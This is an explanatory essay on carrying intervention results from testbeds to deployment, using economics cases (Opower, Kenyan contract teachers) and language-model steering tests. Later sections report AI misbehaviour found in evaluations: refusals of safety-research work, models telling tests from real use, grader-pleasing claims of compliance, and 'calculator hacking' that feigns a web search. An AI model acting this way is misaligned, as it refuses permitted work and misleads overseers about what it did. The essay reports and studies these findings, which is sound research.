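The programmes Vivalt studied varied in content and the Kenyan ones varied in management, whereas *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studies an intervention that hardly changes from place to place. The company Opower sends households letters that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 American electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households.

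Allcott used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101 in two ways. One was to estimate how the effect varied with household features, such as electric heating and a swimming pool, and then plug in the later sites' averages for those features. The other was to reweight the early households until their average features matched those of the later sites.

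| | Average fall in electricity use at the 101 later sites |
|---|---|
| Measured | 1.26% |
| Predicted by reweighting | 1.67% |
| Predicted from household features | 1.92% |

For a national programme, the excess would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. The early sites averaged about 1.7 percent before any adjustment, so reweighting barely helped and the other method made the prediction worse. The later sites had more homes with electric heating, which respond more strongly to the letters, so the prediction rose. But other differences, which the household data didn't record, lowered the true effect by more.

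Allcott traces part of the decline to how sites joined. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Companies often began with their heaviest users and extended the programme to others later. Investor-owned companies mostly joined after early results looked good, and their customers responded less. It makes sense to start where a programme helps most, but this kind of selection affected all ten replications, so their average was misleading.

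In other fields too, organisations can be more willing to be tested when they expect good results. Pritchett and Sandefur describe an experiment that invited 1,419 microfinance institutions to take part in an evaluation. Twice as many replied when the letter cited favourable earlier findings as when it cited unfavourable ones. Selection also occurs at publication. Collins describes a comparison of trials of "nudges", which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 points in 126 trials by two government-style "nudge units". The researchers attribute about 70 percent of the difference to journals' preference for striking results.

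Allcott's results contradict Pritchett and Sandefur's on whether local or foreign evidence is the better guide. For the Opower letters, trials from other sites predicted a site's effect better than a non-experimental comparison at the site itself. The error formulas allow both outcomes. The letters reduced electricity use at every site, by 0.50 to 2.63 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. Before-and-after comparisons had large biases relative to these effects, probably because much else changes electricity use from year to year. The effect of class size, by contrast, seems to differ even in sign between countries, while the Indian comparison had little bias. A government therefore needs some idea of how much the effect varies between sites and how biased the local comparison is before choosing which evidence to rely on.

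### Moving mechanisms instead of programmes

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster think the whole choice is a false one. They write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review on behalf of J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs and promotes randomised trials. In their view, Pritchett and Sandefur would have governments throw away most of what the world knows. They propose using local facts to decide whether foreign evidence applies, in four steps:

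1. Break the theory behind the programme into separate links.
2. Check whether local conditions allow each link to hold.
3. Ask how strong the evidence is for the general change in behaviour that the programme relies on.
4. Ask whether a local organisation can carry the programme out well.

The reason for the third step is that findings about human behaviour should hold in more places than findings about any particular programme. In rural India, regular vaccination camps fully immunised 39 percent of children when parents also received lentils at each visit and metal plates at the end, compared with 6 percent in communities with neither camps nor gifts. Lentils may not attract parents elsewhere, but more than half a dozen trials in five countries found that small changes in price strongly affect whether people take up preventive health care, and the lentils work like a price cut. On this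 view, much more evidence supports a single trial of lentils than a count of identical programmes would suggest.

The framework also led J-PAL to advise against a programme. In a Kenyan trial, teenagers had watched a short video and seen figures on HIV rates among older men. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent. In 2013 Rwanda's president asked J-PAL for lessons from evaluations across Africa, and this programme stood out.

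The theory requires that girls underestimate the extra risk from older men. In a two-week survey, most Rwandan girls already knew that older men carried the higher risk. But pupils greatly overestimated the level of risk. 42 percent thought more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, while the true rate among Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 percent, compared with 28 percent in the Kenyan district. Accurate figures might therefore have made unprotected sex look safer, and J-PAL recommended looking for other approaches.

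The framework's main attraction is that it produced this advice without a new trial, but nobody then ran the programme in Rwanda to check the advice. Bates and Glennerster admit that the programme might have worked there. They also write that if a food incentive for vaccination failed in Sierra Leone because clinics couldn't distribute the food, the original finding about behaviour would still stand. That is true of the mechanism, but to a minister deciding whether to fund the programme, a failure of delivery matters as much as a failure of theory. The Kenyan contract teacher programme could plausibly have passed the framework's first three steps, and the ministry would still have failed the fourth.

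Vivalt welcomes frameworks like this one but doubts that attention to mechanisms will solve the problem, because small details of implementation may often matter more than the mechanism. Vivalt presents this as a worry and doesn't yet have convincing evidence for it. In the AidGrade data, a result from Kenya doesn't predict even other results from Kenya very well. Vivalt also worries that people who reason from earlier studies tend to give too much weight to the favourable ones.

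Martin Williams, who studies public policy, has proposed a similar procedure called mechanism mapping. The planner writes down each step by which the programme is supposed to work, lists what each step assumes about its surroundings, and sets the actual local conditions beside those assumptions. A mismatch shows where the programme needs changing. Here is such a map for the contract teachers, filled in with what Bold and colleagues later found:

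| Step | What it assumes | Conditions in the ministry's schools |
|---|---|---|
| The school hires a capable teacher | Ability matters more than connections | Two-thirds of those hired were friends of staff or committee members |
| The teacher works hard to keep the job | The contract can really end | The union was campaigning for permanent jobs |
| Pay rewards the work | Salaries arrive on time | Salaries were about three months late |

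A careful official might have predicted the late salaries from the ministry's record. The strength of the union's reaction would have been harder to predict, because the national programme itself provoked it. Such a map, like a selection diagram, is useful only if its author thinks of the assumption that will fail.

### Where the comparison with language models holds

Researchers who steer or edit language models also tend to start with settings where the intervention is likely to work. Gong and colleagues kept only prompts on which one verb changed the model's action, and Shih and colleagues chose tasks and layers at which steering worked well. These choices make sense for studying how an intervention works, but the average effects they produce will often overestimate the effects elsewhere. Adding more testbeds helps less than it seems to if researchers selected them all in the same way,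 as Opower's first ten sites show.

Steering and editing interventions can also change implementer, as when a company runs a published vector or edit with its own prompts and settings. The intervention has the same name, as the contract-teacher programme did under the ministry, but its effect may shrink. This happened to the editing method GRACE when researchers added a short instruction. Engineers have one advantage over ministries because they can list every such change, whereas nobody recorded in advance how Kenyan head teachers would choose whom to hire.

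The third similarity is that researchers can't measure the effect of something that stays the same throughout a study. If every prompt in a testbed has the same system prompt, they can't learn from those prompts what a different one would do, just as they can't learn from a trial in one country how its labour market affected the result. Gong and colleagues discovered how much their formatting instructions mattered only by removing them.

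### Where the comparison breaks down

An economist never sees the same pupil with and without the extra teacher. A randomized trial compares different pupils, so it estimates only an average effect, and a comparison without random assignment risks bias. With a language model, a researcher can run the same network on the same input with and without the intervention. If the model always picks the most likely token, the difference between the two scores is the effect on that input. If it samples tokens instead, the researcher can repeat both runs many times and compare the average scores.

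A company with a representative sample of its real inputs can get an unbiased local estimate, so it doesn't face Pritchett and Sandefur's choice between a biased local estimate and an unbiased one from elsewhere. This removes both the bias and the variance across places from the error, leaving only sampling noise and any faults in the scoring. The company can also change one thing at a time, for instance by replacing the system prompt and keeping everything else the same. Bold and colleagues couldn't rerun their trial without the national hiring campaign, so they couldn't tell how much of the ministry's failure the campaign caused.

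The advantage applies only to inputs that already exist. Before a product launches there are no real inputs to rerun, and next year's users may write differently from this year's. The effect can also depend on how people respond to a steered reply or an agent's email, and nobody can observe the same person's response both with and without the intervention. Users may also react to the intervention itself, for example by rewording requests that the model has begun to refuse, much as the Kenyan union reacted to the hiring of 18,000 teachers.

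## Testing an intervention before relying on it

The most informative test of an intervention compares a model's replies with and without it on real inputs. The procedure below ends with that test, after steps to prepare for it, because even a large test would be misleading if the outcome were badly chosen or the sample unrepresentative.

| Step | Problems it can reveal | Problems that can remain |
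|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the effect and outcome that matter in use | A testbed score that doesn't match what users need | Harms that nobody thought to score |
| 2. List what may differ between testbed and deployment | New system prompts, tools, weights or judges | Differences that nobody thought of |
| 3. Sample real inputs and measure their mix | Kinds of input that are more common than expected | Inputs that privacy rules exclude, and next year's inputs |
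| 4. Check overlap | Kinds of real input missing from the testbed | Subtle differences between inputs that look alike |
| 5. Estimate the effect for each kind of input | Kinds on which the intervention backfires | Variation within a kind |
| 6. Reweight by the real mix | An average that reflects the testbed's mix | Errors in the estimates from step 5 |
| 7. Run the intervention on held-out real inputs | Mistakes in the earlier steps | Rare failures and users' reactions |
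| 8. Watch for change after release | Drift in the inputs, and users' reactions | Failures that nobody notices or reports |

### Naming the effect and listing the differences

Suppose a software company's support assistant sometimes describes product features that don't exist, and its engineers have a steering vector meant to prevent this. The claim that the vector makes the model more honest is too vague to test. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, and an intervention class, the set of changes to the model that the answer covers. Here the estimand could be how much the vector changes the share of this month's customer messages that get a reply mentioning an invented feature, as judged by support staff. The intervention class could be adding this vector at one layer and one strength to every token of the reply, in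 which case the result wouldn't cover using the vector at twice that strength.

The company should also decide in advance how large an effect would justify using the vector and how many correct answers it would accept losing.

Next, the engineers list what differs between the testbed and the product. Testing the effect of each difference separately on the testbed takes little work and may rule out a vector before anyone collects real data.

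### Screening across several settings

Reliability predictors computed from the fitting data can identify some poor vectors early, but testing the effect in several settings gives more direct evidence. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for sparse autoencoder features that seemed to make a model start translating. They searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, in four settings that varied the source language, the target language and the instruction language. A feature passed if it was often active at certain points in the prompt and switching it off changed the model's activations in a consistent direction.

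In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings. The researchers then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, while the model translated 862 new texts. Only one feature per model clearly improved translation when doubled and worsened it when set to zero. The table shows how doubling three of the Gemma 2 features changed COMET, an automatic score for translation quality.

| Feature | English to Chinese, English instruction | Chinese to English, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese instruction | Chinese to Japanese, English instruction |
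|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, number 5717 | +4.61 | +2.33 | +5.22 | +3.66 |
| Layer 24, number 8119 | +1.80 | −1.13 | +1.01 | +0.91 |
| Layer 25, number 348 | −1.96 | −19.72 | −4.52 | −8.70 |

A team that tested only English to Chinese might have kept the layer 24 feature, which made translation from Chinese to English worse. The layer 10 feature improved scores in all 23 language settings the researchers tried, by 1.00 to 7.46 points. Its counterpart in Gemma 3 improved scores in 22 of the 23 settings, but the gains were smaller.

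The feature seems to work by making the model more likely to translate at all. On the English-to-Chinese task, Gemma 2 failed to produce a Chinese translation for 35.6 percent of texts. Doubling the feature lowered the failure rate to 21.9 percent, and removing it raised the rate to 52.9 percent. Gemma 3 had less room to improve because it failed on only 10.6 percent of texts without intervention.

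Most of the other features had little effect even in the settings where the researchers had found them. The study is therefore better evidence that frequent activity is a poor sign of a causal effect than that causal effects fail to transfer. In Gemma 3, six other features had effects in the right direction in all four settings, though mostly smaller ones, so the count of one depends on how large an effect has to be. All 23 settings used the same collection of texts in six languages, so adding more like them would not show whether the feature works when a user asks for a translation in the middle of a long chat.

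### Real usage data as test material

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. In these tests, a second model plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, the institute compared them with logs of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

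A simulated session can look artificial because of its task or because of its environment, such as implausible tool results. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues had a model summarise the task in each logged session, then ran those tasks in the simulation. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the simulated sessions used the sabotage tasks instead, the models recognised them much more easily, often citing the high stakes. The environment had become fairly realistic, but the sabotage tasks were still unlike the institute's everyday work.

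Most of the other models scored below 50 percent on the everyday tasks. A model that consistently picks the wrong session has still detected a difference, so a classifier trained on labelled sessions might separate them better. To check for overlap, training such a classifier is safer than asking a model.

The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with safety research. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also refused twice when the researchers used it for their own work, which suggests the simulation alone didn't cause the refusals. However, the logs come from one organisation and one model. A summary also leaves out the user's exact wording and files, which may change how well an intervention works.

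Real data can also show whether the feature an intervention acts on is present in actual use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in some coding tasks used for training, the activations of a version of Mythos 5 suggested that it expected a grader to score its work. Steering against this expectation reduced habits that graders seem to reward, such as declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. Signs of the expectation were rare in transcripts of Anthropic's internal use, so steering would probably have less effect there. But rewriting the training prompts to resemble real use also reduced these habits while lowering the expectation only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter too.

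### Predicting the average effect, then checking it

The support company's engineers could predict the vector's effect in use by sorting a sample of customer messages by kind and measuring the effect on testbed prompts of each kind. In this invented example, the original testbed had no prompts with pasted documents, so the engineers would have to write some.

| Kind of input | Share of testbed | Share of real messages | Change in replies with invented features |
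|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 90% | 60% | −10 points |
| Long conversation | 10% | 30% | −2 points |
| Pasted document | 0% | 10% | +6 points |

The average fall is 9.2 points on the original testbed, but 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 6 points when reweighted by the real mix of inputs. If the engineers had been unable to test pasted documents, they could only have given a range for the reweighted average.

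They then run the vector on real messages they set aside at the start. If the rate falls by 3 points instead of 6, and the gap is too large to be chance, at least one kind probably contains inputs on which the vector has a different effect. For example, real long conversations may include frustrated customers, who are missing from the testbed. The test on real messages gives the better estimate of the vector's average effect today. The estimates by kind still show where the vector backfires and what would happen if the mix changed.

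### How many real prompts a test needs

A small test on real inputs can estimate an intervention's effect on them more accurately than a result from another setting. Suppose the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.15. By Pritchett and Sandefur's argument about trials run in other countries, an estimate from another setting then has a mean squared error of at least 0.15² = 0.0225, even if it comes from a million prompts.

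In a paired test, engineers run each real prompt with and without the intervention and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over n independent random prompts is unbiased and has a variance of 0.25/n. With 12 prompts, the variance is 0.0208, which is below 0.0225. For a yes-or-no score, a standard deviation of 0.5 means the intervention changes the outcome on roughly a quarter of prompts.

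The break-even point depends on how much effects vary. In the study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, the net effects on three datasets were 26, 10 and 6 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much variation, the real test needs 23 prompts to do better.

Doing better than an imported estimate isn't the same as being precise enough for a decision:

| Real prompts | Variance of the average | Approximate 95 percent margin |
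|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0208 | ±0.28 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | 0.0006 | ±0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | ±0.01 |

These figures require a random sample of real inputs. Twelve prompts from the company's engineers don't meet that requirement because they come from a different source. The engineers must also choose the vector's layer and strength before using the held-out prompts. If they test 20 settings on 100 prompts each and none has a real effect, the best setting will still seem to have an effect of about 0.09 by chance, assuming the errors are independent.

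### Replaying conversations before release

OpenAI has tested forecasts from real conversations on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in actual use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

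When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. For prohibited content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

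The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the causes of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and prompts then matched actual use, so any remaining gap came from the replay software and its tools. These caused most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

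Williams and colleagues replaced the whole model instead of steering it, but a company can run the same check on an intervention before release. It first replays the logged conversations through its current model, without the intervention, and compares the new replies with the logged ones. A gap between them shows that the replay is faulty.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, the researchers had another model simulate the results of tool calls. At first, their judge, also a model, mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, once the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The researchers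 had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the sessions apart.

Models are also less likely to recognise a test when it uses real prompts. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of sessions from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

Each replay covers only one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but tests of steering may need more turns because some vectors cause repetition only later in a conversation.

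### What privacy rules leave out

Williams and colleagues used data only from people who allowed it, with identifying details automatically removed. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their sample could not show whether a vector behaves differently on attached files.

Researchers outside the company have even less to work with, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9 percent of comparisons, the forecasts from public data still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often.

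Another approach is to have software read the conversations and report only totals. In trials before release, Anthropic used its tool Clio to analyse 40,000 conversations per model on each of two products. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups of conversations below a minimum size. Strongly negative emotional expression by the model was too rare to appear. If the minimum were 20 conversations, a sample of 40,000 would hide anything rarer than 1 in 2,000.

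### Rare failures

An intervention can improve average performance and still cause a rare, serious failure, such as sending one customer's details to another. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, so if a test of n prompts finds no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

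If twelve test prompts produce no failures, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 22 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure, and a product that handles a million messages a day could still have 100 failures a day at that rate. If the judge misses half of all failures, the test needs twice as many prompts to reach the same bound. Messages from the same customer also aren't independent. At the extreme, if either all of a customer's messages fail or none do, 30,000 messages from 300 customers provide only 300 independent observations.

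Searching for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. With about 700,000 conversations, the simple rule gives a bound of 0.0004 percent for one known kind. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for new kinds at about 0.003 percent. They assumed their audit would find anything occurring at least ten times and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The audit found no new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4, but they warn that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

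A better-targeted sample can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a classifier marks 1 percent of prompts as risky, and failures occur only among those. Testing 300 of the marked prompts without a failure bounds the failure rate in that group at 1 percent, and the overall rate at 1 in 10,000. This advantage disappears if the classifier misses some dangerous prompts, so the rest of the traffic needs testing too. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety tests.

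The same rule limits what screening can show. If the 23 language settings had been a random sample of all settings, an effect with the right sign in all 23 could still reverse in up to about 12 percent of the others.

### Watching for change after release

Engineers can release an intervention in stages, and *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual ones. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live traffic but users never see its output, so engineers can't learn how users react to it. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of the traffic, and engineers compare its quality and cost with the old version's. A/B tests measure effects on the business.

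Live traffic can also contain requests that old logs lack. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a replay leaves out any work that never entered the system. If customers stopped asking about refunds because the assistant always refused, the logs will contain few refund questions, but customers may start asking again once a vector reduces refusals.

A good result can also go out of date. If pasted documents rose from 10 to 40 percent of the support company's messages and single questions fell to 30 percent, the vector's average benefit would drop from 6 points to 1.2, even with the same model and vector. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

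Drift affects canary releases too, because traffic may change during the comparison, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes. Randomly assigning users to the two versions over the same period keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies only to that period, so engineers need to keep measuring. *SAGE* (2026) describes a job-search service that scores the relevance of its results every day, which can reveal a decline before people start using the service less. A company could monitor an intervention by leaving it off for a small random share of traffic and continuing to compare the two groups.

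Failures found in use can become new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote evaluations based on the failures. It reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. Such tests are good for checking whether a known failure still occurs, but they don't measure how common it is, because they contain only difficult cases.

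### Steering in released products

Steering has had only a small role in products. In 2024 Anthropic offered the public a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge, but it was online for only 24 hours, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes it as a research demo. Anthropic also let selected developers steer some of Claude's features, but told them that the service was for experiments, not production use. Goedecke suggests that steering is uncommon partly because companies able to steer their models can also train them to behave as intended.

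In June 2026 steering appeared among the safeguards for a major public model, Claude Fable 5. According to the model's original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit its effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. The card listed prompt changes, steering vectors and light fine-tuning as the methods, but not which of them applied to a given request, so it is unclear how much Anthropic relied on steering. Users would not know when the safeguard was active.

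Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The revised system card describes a different method that passes such requests to a less capable model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from this that companies should guarantee how a model behaves when it runs, as well as what they train it to do.

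The episode also shows why tests should look for side effects. Early prototypes of the original safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic describes as apparent distress, in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic then tracked signs of this distress and found no increase in the version it launched. Keeping the safeguard secret would still have made problems harder to find after release, because a user whose answer was weakened by mistake could not tell that a safeguard was the cause.

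Anthropic expected the original safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain only about nine affected ones, far too few to measure the effect. When an intervention applies this rarely, testers need two samples. They need requests that trigger it to measure its effect and find false alarms, and other requests to find cases it misses.
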